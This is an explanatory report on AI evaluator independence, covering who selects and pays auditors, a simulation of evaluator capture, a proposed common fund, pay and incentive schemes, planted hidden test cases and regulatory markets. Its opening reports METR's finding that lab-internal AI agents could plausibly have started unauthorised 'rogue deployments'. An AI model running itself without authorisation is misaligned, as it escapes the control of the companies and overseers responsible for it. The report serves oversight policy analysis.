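Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can still publish unwelcome findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's authorisation. METR had more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, and it took no payment from the companies. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a company that dislikes the findings can decline to take part again.

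Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, following a voluntary accord with the White House in September. When the audited company pays for the audit, it usually hires the auditor itself, as these companies will. Kalkar and colleagues object that the accord endorses self-regulation. The companies may also choose auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls exist, because those standards are due a month after the hiring deadline.

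### Who selects and pays under the new laws

Several American laws and bills would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a government licenses or designates. Others require only an independent auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare the main laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Must developers be evaluated? | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
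| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No, it is a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | No authority specified |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers every six months | The Commerce Department |

Approving evaluators is separate from choosing one for a particular company. In their comparison, Kalkar and colleagues don't identify anyone under these four measures who would assign evaluators to developers or pay them on the public's behalf. Unless the detailed rules say otherwise, developers will probably choose and pay their own evaluators. A government licence may keep out incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified and still underreported pollution.

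Kalkar and colleagues describe California's SB 813 as leaving developers free to go without evaluation, so an evaluator with a state designation still has to attract customers. Connecticut gives companies a reason to take part, because those that pass can use the result to support their case in a civil lawsuit. That benefit also gives companies more reason to look for a lenient evaluator if they can choose among the five.

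Illinois comes closest to dealing with payment, by requiring auditors to be "financially independent" of frontier companies. A strict reading could exclude an auditor who relies on a developer's fees. But American rules for financial auditors restrict investments, jobs and business relationships with a client but allow the client to pay for the audit. If Illinois interprets independence in the same way, developers will continue to pay their own auditors there.

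The draft federal law from Obernolte and Trahan would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. An evaluator who missed a danger through carelessness would therefore owe no damages. Private evaluators would risk no more money in lawsuits than salaried officials, but unlike those officials, they might need to please the developer to get more work.

### A simulation of evaluator capture

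In October 2026, Dave and colleagues simulated what might happen if an evaluator depended on revenue from the companies it evaluated. Six imaginary AI companies competed for customers over 40 monthly rounds while an evaluator published their scores on 13 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Language models made decisions for the companies, their funders and a regulator in one version, and fixed rules made them in another.

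The simulated evaluator became a business that sold extra attempts and early information about new tests. A company could pay to submit up to ten versions of its model each round, and the best score counted. This raises scores even if the models don't improve. If a score has an average of *µ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is roughly

*µ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

For ten attempts, the formula adds about 2.1 standard deviations, but it overstates the effect when there are few attempts. The true figure for normally distributed scores is about 1.5, so if luck typically moves a score by 2 points, ten attempts would add about 3 points.

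In two pairs of runs with language models, selling these services widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction by 0.011 and 0.008. Scores were typically around 0.7. With these sales, the leading companies became more dominant in the rule-based version and less dominant in the version with language models, but both differences could be due to chance.

Some of the simulation's assumptions made an effect easier to see. Dave and colleagues assumed that buying early access moved a company's beliefs 70 per cent of the way towards the evaluator's hidden scoring method. They chose that figure partly so that the effect would stand out from random variation. They also removed the usual delay before scores came out. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its two pairs of runs can suggest only the direction of the effect.

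The simulation also assumes that the evaluator sells these advantages, so it can't show how likely a real evaluator is to sell them. It covers benchmark scores, not safety audits. But an honest evaluator can plausibly produce misleading results, and there is a precedent. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

Safety audits could suffer from a similar problem if a developer were allowed to commission several and publish only the most favourable. If three honest evaluators each had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a danger, the developer would have about a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report. Requiring every commissioned audit to appear on a public register would prevent much of this, even if developers continued to pay.

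### A fund that every developer pays into

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution, a law that would require AI companies to pay into a common fund. Fees would depend on the company and the expected work. The fund's administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and a separate body would decide who was qualified to evaluate.

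To get a job, evaluators would submit plans for what they would test and how. A committee would reject proposals that fell short on expertise, security or staffing before comparing prices. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't ask for a more lenient one.

The administrator would pay in stages, as the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its final assessment. Certified staff would have to do the work and follow the approved plan, or document and justify any changes. An evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, so it would have little ability to reward the ones it preferred.

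Companies in other industries can already be required to pay for inspectors they didn't choose. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. In the United States, public companies must contribute to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the quality of their auditors' work. The board doesn't assign auditors to companies, however, so it is a precedent only for collecting the money.

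### How the fund compares with Gujarat

Under the proposed fund, a company would neither choose its evaluator nor control the fee, the same two features that broke the financial link in Gujarat. But a committee would choose evaluators by merit, not at random as in Gujarat. That makes sense when an expert on biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks, but it gives the committee more discretion and companies a reason to lobby it. Selecting at random from the qualified bidders would keep some of the protection Gujarat had.

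Price competition could also make evaluations less thorough. In Gujarat's old market, competition drove prices below the cost of honest work, and the new flat fee removed that pressure. An AI evaluator could win a job with a low bid that covers only the minimum acceptable testing. The fund could reduce this risk by fixing a fee for each type of evaluation and letting applicants compete only on quality.

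Fixing the price would be harder for AI evaluations than for pollution audits because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to understand a strange result. Milestone payments reward evaluators for finishing the plan, and an evaluator who notices a worrying sign on the last day may have no budget for another ten days of tests. Kalkar and colleagues would allow justified changes to the plan and reserve part of the fund for retesting and repeat studies, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The reserve would help most if evaluators could get money from it within days.

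Gujarat's back-checks are also more demanding than the routine quality reviews in the proposal, because they repeat the tests. Kalkar and colleagues would have reviewers read the records of a mix of random, important and disputed evaluations. Repeating tests should be easier for AI in one way, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model for a second team, whereas a plant can run its filters only on inspection day.

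Repeating a test can show that an evaluator invented or misread a result, but not whether a better test would have found a danger. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would therefore suit only the routine part of AI evaluation. If an unusually skilled evaluator found a dangerous ability that the second team missed, a bonus for agreement would penalise the better work. Kalkar and colleagues instead suggest giving more future assignments to evaluators whose work passes review, a mild form of performance pay that depends on reviewers who can recognise good work.

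The most important differences from Gujarat may be in the market for evaluators. The trial could choose from dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can test a frontier model, and Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends and views. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. A common fund might produce honest reports about AI models, but developers would have less reason to act on them if no authority could impose a penalty.

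### Whether a common fund would depend on the industry

A company that can't choose its evaluator might still influence the body that chooses it. Washington Mutual's regulator, for instance, had a reason to be lenient because it relied on the bank's fees. If the six companies in the White House accord split the cost of an evaluation fund equally, each would provide about 17 per cent of the fund, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided of its regulator's funding.

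A compulsory levy would make that share less dangerous. A savings bank like Washington Mutual could change its legal status and take its fees to a different regulator, but an AI developer couldn't escape a national levy so easily. Kalkar and colleagues would also require payment in advance, reserves, and outside approval of the budget and fees. They contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

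Even a compulsory levy can give an industry some influence over how a public body works. Kalkar and colleagues cite American drug companies' fees as a model, but Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and the Food and Drug Administration first negotiates its performance commitments, including review deadlines, with the industry. AI companies could similarly accept a generous levy in return for a promise that no evaluation would take more than three weeks.

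The fund would also have an interest in the industry's growth if most of its income came from fees for evaluating new models. A long pause in releases would reduce its income just when evaluators might need more time to investigate. Charging companies by size and adding some public money would make its income steadier. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the American government and vehicle makers, and it keeps its funders away from the committees that review its research. A government contribution would bring political risks, but neither the government nor the companies could then close the fund by withholding their share.

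## Proposals for changing how public AI evaluators are paid

A common fund would change who hires outside evaluators, but the government's own testers would keep their fixed salaries. Proposals for changing those salaries range from raising them to making part of them depend on how an evaluator's judgments turn out. Several of these ideas come from other fields.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Origin |
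|---|---|---|
| Allowances and special pay scales | Recruitment | Already in use in Britain, and part of H.R. 9363 |
| A body outside government pay limits | Recruitment | Proposed for AI by Brundage and colleagues and Kalkar and colleagues |
| Bonuses linked to market prices | Effort | Borrowed from Tung and Henderson's plan for bank examiners |
| Deferred pay and clawback | Effort and loyalty | Borrowed from banking |
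| Promotion based on reviewed judgments | Accuracy | Extends a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues for evaluation organisations |
| Scored forecasts | Accuracy | Borrowed from weather forecasting |
| Hidden test cases | Effort and accuracy | Proposed for AI by Kalkar and colleagues, who took it from forensic science |
| Cooling-off periods with pay | Loyalty | Brundage and colleagues propose the wait; the pay is borrowed from finance |
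| Tours of duty | Recruitment | Michael Kratsios's preference for the American centre |

### Higher fixed pay

Allowances like Britain's and special pay scales like the one in H.R. 9363 help recruit staff, and the Mexican trial suggests that they do not necessarily attract less committed people. They do little to make staff work harder unless careless staff are likely to lose their jobs.

Special pay scales can also lose value through inflation. If the British institute froze its scale for five years while prices rose by 3 per cent a year, £105,000 would buy what about £91,000 bought at the start.

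### The accounting watchdog as a model

Some proposals would avoid government pay rules. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards for the firms auditing AI developers, inspect those firms' work and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. A government would have final approval of the standards. The non-profit could pay more than the government does, which they consider critical when the industry it oversees is so lucrative. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that freeing an oversight body from government salary caps may be wise. The body they propose would not evaluate models itself, so testers at government institutes would not benefit unless a government reorganised its institute along the same lines.

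Brundage and colleagues take as their model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act lets it pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. From 2009 to 2025, its chair earned $672,676 a year and the other four board members earned $546,891 each, according to Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Its 2026 budget included $272.9 million for a staff of a little over 800, or roughly $330,000 each, presumably including benefits.

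These salaries were less secure than they looked, because the SEC has to approve the PCAOB's budget every year. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had long objected to the board's pay. As a commissioner in 2007 he voted against its budget over this, arguing that if the SEC did not oversee those salaries "nobody else can", a remark he repeated in *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026). In December 2025 the board voted unanimously to cut its chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent. Ho expected the new salaries to be about $323,000 for the chair and $317,000 for the other members. The board also cut the pay of its best-paid staff and planned to reduce its workforce from 864 to 817.

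Besides approving the cuts, the SEC removed four of the five board members and eliminated significant funds for recruitment and relocation, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. An attempt in Congress to abolish the PCAOB had already failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). In August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November, Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board's 2027 budget, which still needs the SEC's approval, is $350 million. That is 12 per cent less than in 2025.

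A compulsory industry fee did not fully protect the PCAOB's budget either. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) records that the White House budget office applied automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though companies, not taxpayers, fund it. The board had to set aside $20.6 million for 2026. It can use such money the following year, so the rule mainly delays spending rather than reducing it.

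Some of these cuts may do little harm. Ho reports that the PCAOB's budget grew by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and an outgoing member complained that it had underspent by over 7 per cent a year on average since 2018. Most staff kept their salaries. But one board member worried about retaining talented staff and attracting leaders, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

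Even after the cut, the chair earns more than H.R. 9363 would allow any AI expert, so the model still gets around the federal pay cap. But a law permitting high salaries doesn't stop a hostile overseer from cutting them. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members and would fund the board from diverse sources, which should make it harder for one government to do what the SEC did. A law could also set salaries by formula and keep them out of the yearly budget review.

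### Tung and Henderson's contract

Higher fixed pay leaves the original objection unanswered. Tung and Henderson designed their contract for bank examiners to answer it. It works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the agency credits the examiner with "phantom" securities. The examiner owns nothing, but the agency later pays whatever the matching real securities are worth. This avoids problems with insider trading and government ownership of banks.
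2. Most of the credit follows the price of the bank's subordinated debt, which ranks behind its other debts if it fails. The rest follows its share price.
3. The agency adjusts for movements across the whole industry, so the examiner doesn't profit from a general boom.
4. Each credit pays out after three to five years. New credits keep arriving, so the examiner always has several outstanding.
5. A separate bonus rewards the examiner for closing a failing bank at the right time.

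The mix of debt and shares matters because shareholders keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds, while lenders get only the agreed interest and can lose everything if it fails. Suppose an examiner receives $20,000 of phantom securities, either 80 per cent debt and 20 per cent shares, or half of each. The price changes in this example are invented.

| What the bank does | 80% debt | 50% debt |
|---|---|---|
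| Makes risky loans (shares rise 15%, debt falls 8%) | Loses $680 | Gains $700 |
| Makes sound loans (shares rise 15%, debt rises 1%) | Gains $760 | Gains $1,600 |
| Fails (both become worthless) | Loses $20,000 | Loses $20,000 |

An examiner whose credit is 80 per cent debt has a reason to stop the risky loans and allow the sound ones. If only half the credit is debt, the examiner profits from both kinds of loan. The risky loans lose the examiner money only when debt makes up more than about 65 per cent of the credit. Tung and Henderson don't prescribe a ratio, because they think it should depend on the bank, the agency and the times.

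If an agency credited an examiner with $20,000 a year and paid out each credit after four years, the examiner would have up to $80,000 at stake. The agency would still hold that money, so it wouldn't have to recover it from an examiner who might have spent it.

The delay also helps when investors are wrong, as they were about Washington Mutual. An examiner who expected the bank to fail within three years would have stood to lose money by waiting, even while prices were high.

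The closure bonus is harder to calculate. It should be larger when the deposit insurance fund loses less, but nobody observes what the fund would have lost if the examiner had waited. Tung and Henderson suggest estimating this from features that make failures expensive, such as overdue loans. Suppose closing a bank today costs the fund $100 million, waiting six months would have cost an estimated $200 million, and the bonus is $300 for each million saved. The examiner gets $30,000. If the estimate for waiting were $150 million, the bonus would be $15,000.

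They would also consider a penalty for closing a bank so early that the fund loses nothing. That could punish the right decision, because the fund would also lose nothing if a bank were closed just before its debts exceeded its assets.

Critics objected to giving regulators a stake in banks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Principal-Agent Problem Meets the Public Sector* quotes the blogger Matthew Phillips, who said it would "completely change the role of the regulator". Tung and Henderson concede that bonuses might displace public spirit, and that some examiners might feel free to forgo the money and work less. They reply that examiners chosen for their commitment to the public interest had just failed to protect it. They also accept that a bank's managers usually affect its value far more than an examiner does, but argue that an examiner's influence matters most when a bank takes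 excessive risks.

Neither reply addresses Rasmusen's objection that examiners may follow agency policy. An examiner can't protect a bonus by being tough if superiors forbid tough action, so the agency's leaders would need phantom debt too. Some staff would also probably leave, as some did at the American agencies where Chen and colleagues studied performance pay.

Tung and Henderson (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, also propose an auction in which examiners bid for the banks they want to supervise. Bids would reveal what examiners know about their own skills and about the banks. If nobody bid for a bank, for instance, managers would have a reason to look at it more closely. They also discuss the danger that examiners might bid for a bank because they hoped to work there later. An auction would probably add little at an AI institute, which would have few developers to assign and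 few people qualified to test each kind of danger.

### What could replace bank securities

Phantom shares in an AI developer would give evaluators a bad incentive. Suppose releasing a model would raise the developer's value by 5 per cent but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that bankrupts it. The share price should rise by about 4.9 per cent. An evaluator with $80,000 of phantom shares would gain about $3,900 from the release and only another $40 from halving the risk.

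Phantom debt would be somewhat better, since lenders don't share in the profits. But the price of a developer's debt probably depends much more on whether its data centres pay for themselves than on the risk of rare disasters. Lenders also lose no more if a developer goes bankrupt after killing thousands of people than if it goes bankrupt for lack of customers. After the worst disasters, there might be no market left in which to settle the contract.

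Insurance premiums are another possible measure, but Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the operational risks of using AI and less well for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Assessing those development risks is a large part of a public evaluator's job.

An agency could instead count the serious faults that other people find in the six months after an evaluator clears a model. Such faults would turn up often enough to measure. But popular models attract more outside testers, so their evaluators would look worse. An evaluator who persuaded the company to fix faults before release would also need credit for them. Even a good measure of ordinary faults might do little to predict which evaluators would notice a catastrophic one.

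### Deferred pay and clawback

An employer can hold back part of someone's pay for several years or recover money it has already paid (clawback). Both ideas are borrowed from banking. *Deferring Banker Pay* (2013) describes the usual complaint that poorly designed annual bonuses encouraged bankers to take risks that hurt shareholders and financial stability in the long run. Public evaluators rarely have a large bonus to defer, so an agency would have to hold back salary or add a new payment.

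The condition for losing withheld pay matters more than the amount. The official in the earlier example would give up £5,000 of comfort to run ten more days of tests, which would cut the chance of a miss by one percentage point. Suppose the agency withholds £20,000 a year for five years and keeps the £100,000 if anyone blames the official for a miss. If a miss has a 30 per cent chance of leading to blame, the extra tests reduce the official's expected loss by only £300. But if the agency keeps the money when an official skips planned tests or invents results, even a 5 per cent chance of getting caught makes the expected loss from skipping tests £5,000.

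A penalty for skipping tests also doesn't push officials to refuse every model, because officials who skip tests can be penalised even if they refuse the model.

However, £20,000 a year is a lot to withhold from someone who has already taken a pay cut to join. Someone on a two-year contract would still be waiting for the money long after leaving. A government that holds £100,000 of an official's pay might also look for a pretext to keep it, so an independent panel would have to decide each case.

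### Promotion based on reviewed judgments

An agency that can't wait for outcomes can judge evaluators' decisions by the evidence available when they were made. Reviewers from another team could read a sample of each evaluator's work, including decisions to clear a model, and the agency could use their verdicts in promotions and contract renewals.

Kalkar and colleagues propose similar reviews for outside evaluation organisations. Their oversight body would mark each sampled evaluation as accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. An organisation that reached an unsupported conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

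Promotion from Level 5 to Level 6 at the British institute already adds about £20,000 a year, and SEC lawyers seem to have taken on harder cases when promotion offered them more. But reviewers can misjudge a team, as the Federal Reserve's did with the one supervising Silicon Valley Bank. It would help if reviewers redid some of the tests instead of only reading the report, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for checking audits.

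Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This measure is useful for checking a method but a poor basis for promoting evaluators, because an evaluator who noticed something everyone else missed would look unreliable.

### Scoring evaluators' forecasts

An AI institute could assess its evaluators' forecasts with the Brier score, which weather forecasters can use to check the accuracy of their probabilities. Before a release, an evaluator might estimate the probability *p* that outside researchers will get round the model's safeguards within 90 days. The score is (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

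The best strategy is to be honest. If the evaluator really believes the chance is *q*, the score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The evaluator can't change the first part by misreporting her estimate, and the second part is zero only when she reports what she believes. She loses as much by exaggerating a danger by 15 percentage points as by understating it by 15, so the score doesn't favour either approval or refusal.

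The penalties for misreporting are small, though. Suppose an evaluator believes the chance is 20 per cent but reports 5 per cent to please a developer. If her bonus falls by £1,000 multiplied by the score, the lie costs her £22.50 on average. For a rare disaster, reporting 1 per cent when she believes 2 per cent costs her only 10 pence on average. Forecast scores are therefore more useful for recording someone's judgment over dozens of ordinary questions than for rewarding care over catastrophes.

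Evaluators can also affect the events they predict. An evaluator's warning about a weakness may prompt the company to fix it, which makes the forecast look wrong. The institute could score only forecasts about models that have not changed, or have a second team test the original version.

### Hidden test cases

Dangers planted for evaluators to find could help managers judge individual staff as well as help researchers compare pay schemes. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take independent proficiency tests, as forensic laboratory staff do, and would hide the tests in routine work where feasible.

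An institute could plant a harmless hidden ability in a test model, such as writing in a secret code, to stand in for a dangerous one. It should also include models that look suspicious but have no planted ability, or evaluators could score well by raising an alarm every time.

The penalty needed to encourage careful testing is much smaller for planted dangers than for real ones. Suppose a fifth of an evaluator's cases are planted dangers, and ten more days of testing raises the chance of finding one from 60 to 80 per cent. Skipping those days then has a 4 per cent chance of causing a miss that managers will notice. A penalty of £125,000 would be enough to justify £5,000 of effort, compared with £1.67 million if the official were penalised only after a real disaster. That is still a lot of money, but it is only about six years of the extra pay from a promotion. Managers would have to avoid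 punishing one unlucky miss so heavily, and could judge evaluators on their results over many tests instead.

Hidden tests take up time that evaluators could spend on real models, and they may be hard to disguise. Someone testing the next model from a famous developer will probably know that it is real. With the developer's help, the institute could slip an altered version in among several genuine ones, or plant evidence of bad behaviour in an AI agent's records. Even then, the tests would cover only dangers that somebody had already thought of.

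### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues would relax their proposed cooling-off periods if a long wait excluded too many experts. People who had recently left a company could then help audit it as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but could not lead the audit. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. This is looser than the AEF-1 standard, but many experts can't easily sell the shares they own in private companies.

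Having to wait unpaid before joining a company makes a job less attractive to people who expect to return to industry. Some financial firms pay departing staff while they wait, an arrangement known as garden leave, and governments could do the same. Suppose an evaluator earning £115,000 a year has a company offer of £225,000. A six-month wait would cost her £112,500 in company pay, and garden leave at her current salary would replace £57,500 of that. If 12 people a year left on these terms, garden leave would cost £690,000, or about 1 per cent of the British institute's yearly funding.

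This might not do much to reduce leniency. A developer that badly wants to hire her can add the missing £55,000 to a signing bonus, so that she loses no money by waiting. The delay does more to protect confidential information, since her knowledge of the government's tests goes out of date. Her technical skills might also go out of date, unless she could spend the six months at a university or a standards body.

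### Tours of duty

Kratsios wants tours of duty to attract experts, whereas bank regulators use fixed terms to keep examiners "fresh and learning", as an official quoted by Tung and Henderson put it. The official said the lead examiner at each bank stays for up to five years and then moves on.

They warn that someone who knows the end date can leave problems for a successor. Their example comes from a newspaper column about China, which rotated its governors to stop them building up personal power. The governors moved on soon after opening new schools and didn't have to deal with the shoddy construction. Similarly, an evaluator who clears an AI model in the last month of a two-year tour will probably be gone before anyone discovers a mistake.

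Longer tours or deferred pay that continues after a tour ends would reduce this problem. Where people go next also matters. A scientist on leave from a university can return to a job that no AI developer controls, while an engineer from a developer may want to go back to the company whose models she has been testing.

### The case for keeping fixed salaries

Several of these schemes require an agency to recognise good work before it can reward it. Defenders of fixed salaries can reasonably question why an agency that can recognise good work also needs to pay extra for it. If reviewers can tell that an evaluator stopped too early, they can send the work back before the model is released. Bonuses might also make reviews less useful, because evaluators would have a financial reason to hide their doubts from reviewers and their best methods from colleagues.

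Brundage and colleagues describe several practices that would work with auditors on a fixed salary. Auditors would write down their questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing any results, so they couldn't change the criteria afterwards. They would keep records detailed enough for another team to repeat the work. Lead auditors would sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing, according to the paper. A public summary would include what the audit covered and how confident the auditors were in their conclusions.

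Kalkar and colleagues would add professional certification, with regular renewal and a code of conduct. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. An evaluator who found no problems in a week of testing but thought a week was too short could then say so, and a company could not pass by withholding information.

The Gujarat trial provides some support for this approach, although it combined a flat fee with repeat tests by independent engineers. Peer review would be a weaker check if the reviewers had the same training, friends and possible future employers as the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards against bias because expertise and good intentions were not enough.

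Letting the American centre publish its assessments again would also make its evaluators' reputations matter more. This would cost much less than a bonus scheme, and nobody would have to put a price on a catastrophe.

Reviews also need consequences, or an evaluator who dislikes tedious work can ignore them. An agency can do this without bonuses, for example by considering the reviews when it decides who leads the next evaluation and whose contract to renew.

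## Proposals to make insurers and private regulators bear the cost of mistakes

A government could keep its officials on fixed salaries and leave most safety judgements to private organisations that lose money when they are wrong. Under some proposals, the government would license private regulators and revoke the licences of those that do badly. Under others, it would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer pays for part of any harm.

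### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that a government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch later. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee. He and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019.

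An outcome could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a more general principle. The main example for advanced AI concerns biological weapons. The government would announce a date after which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license companies whose methods give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the companies often at first, and make its requirements more specific as it learned.

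All licensed regulators would have to meet the government's standard, so Hadfield and Clark expect them to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency. If one fell short, the government could attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Suppose a licence is worth £20 million in future profits and the government would revoke it after half of all misses. If ten more days of testing cut the chance of a miss by one percentage point, they would be worth £100,000 to the regulator, compared with £600 to the salaried official in the earlier example.

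But the regulator also has customers to keep. If a developer that dislikes delays brings the regulator £2 million of profit, a 5 per cent chance of losing its business cancels out the £100,000. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They point to the credit rating agencies, and to the American aviation regulator, whose underfunded oversight of Boeing preceded the 737 MAX crashes. They also doubt that competition would work if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI. With few customers there would be few regulators, and a government might hesitate to close one.

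*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme meant to give developers a reason to avoid lenient private regulators. A developer certified by one of these regulators gets protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. If the government revokes a regulator's licence, all of that regulator's customers lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This threat is strong, perhaps too strong to carry out against a regulator that has certified most of the industry. The protection also weakens developers' financial incentive to prevent misuse.

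Hadfield and Clark argue that even if governments could hire top engineers, public employment would not give them the incentives or support to develop new ways of testing AI. Their case against relying on government staff is more about this lack of innovation than about how carefully the staff would work.

### Bounties and vigilant incentives

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to work out how a government should pay private regulators in such a market. Its model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, which cost it 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time. A regulator that doesn't invest catches none. Each company sees whether its regulator invested and then decides whether to be safe.

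The companies race in pairs for a prize worth 100 units. If both are safe, each earns 49 on average, which is half the prize minus 1 for safety measures. A company that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast and beats a safe rival, but it has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster, in which case it loses the prize. Its expected earnings against a safe rival are 100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60, so each company is tempted to skip safety, even though each earns only 30 if both do.

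A good regulator removes the incentive to race unsafely by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the safe speed. This cuts the expected earnings from racing unsafely against a safe rival from 60 to 44. Companies therefore do best by being safe if their regulator has good tests and unsafe if it doesn't. The model also includes companies that are always safe or always unsafe.

Nobody in the model calculates the best strategy. Regulators and companies tend to copy others of their own kind who earn more, and occasionally one tries something different at random. If a new strategy always earns *d* more than the old one, the chance that it spreads from one member to a whole group of *N* is

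1/(1 + Σ *e*^(−*βdj*)), summed over *j* from 1 to *N* − 1.

Here *β* measures how strongly the members copy success. A strategy that earns no more than the old one has a chance of 1/*N*, and the chance rises with *d*. Bova and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate how much time the market would spend in each combination of strategies.

The government could pay regulators a bounty only when they catch an unsafe company. Alternatively, it could pay them a "vigilant incentive" unless they miss an unsafe company. The table compares a regulator's profit under each scheme when the payment is 2 units.

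| What companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Bounties make testing profitable only while companies are unsafe. A regulator that spends 1 unit on good tests then expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in bounties, a profit of 0.2. When companies respond to the tests by becoming safe, the regulator earns no bounties and loses the unit it spent. It stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues mostly used a payment of 1.2 rather than 2, which is too small for a bounty to cover the cost of testing even when every company is unsafe.

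A vigilant incentive rewards the regulator for deterring companies. A regulator with good tests keeps its payment of 2 units, spends 1 and makes a profit of 1. Without good tests, the companies would be unsafe, and the regulator would fail to catch them and lose the payment. The incentive is weaker when companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, because the regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both companies in a race, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

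The bottom row of the table shows another weakness. If companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by skipping the tests and collecting the payment anyway. In the model, regulators sometimes become complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns.

Bounties could cause the same problem at a government institute. If it paid evaluators for each dangerous ability they found, a team that made developers more careful would reduce its own pay. Paying evaluators to find planted dangers avoids this, because managers can keep planting them however safe the real models become. Bova and colleagues also warn about hidden bounties, such as a rating system that gives the best reputation, and so the most work, to regulators who report the most violations.

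### What the government has to detect

Vigilant incentives work only if the government finds out which unsafe companies a regulator has missed. The model assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a fraction *m* of the misses, and that the payment is *g*. A regulator with good tests makes *g* − 1, while a careless one expects to keep *g*(1 − *m*). Investing is therefore worthwhile only if

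*m* > 1/*g*.

With a payment of 2, the government has to discover more than half of the misses, and with a payment of 1.2, more than 83 per cent. Raising the payment to 10 lowers the requirement to 10 per cent, but in the model very high payments cause over-regulation, because regulators keep slowing companies down even where society would prefer them to take the risk. If a danger becomes visible only in a catastrophe, the government may discover almost no misses before it is too late.

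Bova and colleagues conclude that the government must understand the newest AI systems and monitor companies independently. That probably means employing its own testers.

In the model, direct government regulation of companies reduces risk more than this market does, but it also over-regulates more. This comparison doesn't help settle the argument about salaries, because the model assumes that a government regulator always uses good tests, which critics of fixed salaries doubt.

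### Mandatory insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that the law should require AI developers to carry liability insurance. He mainly criticizes the use of private auditors that developers choose and pay, including the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in recent laws and bills. He says little about officials' salaries, and he doubts government because he thinks legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do. He adds that if a government could reliably police private auditors, it would have little reason to use them.

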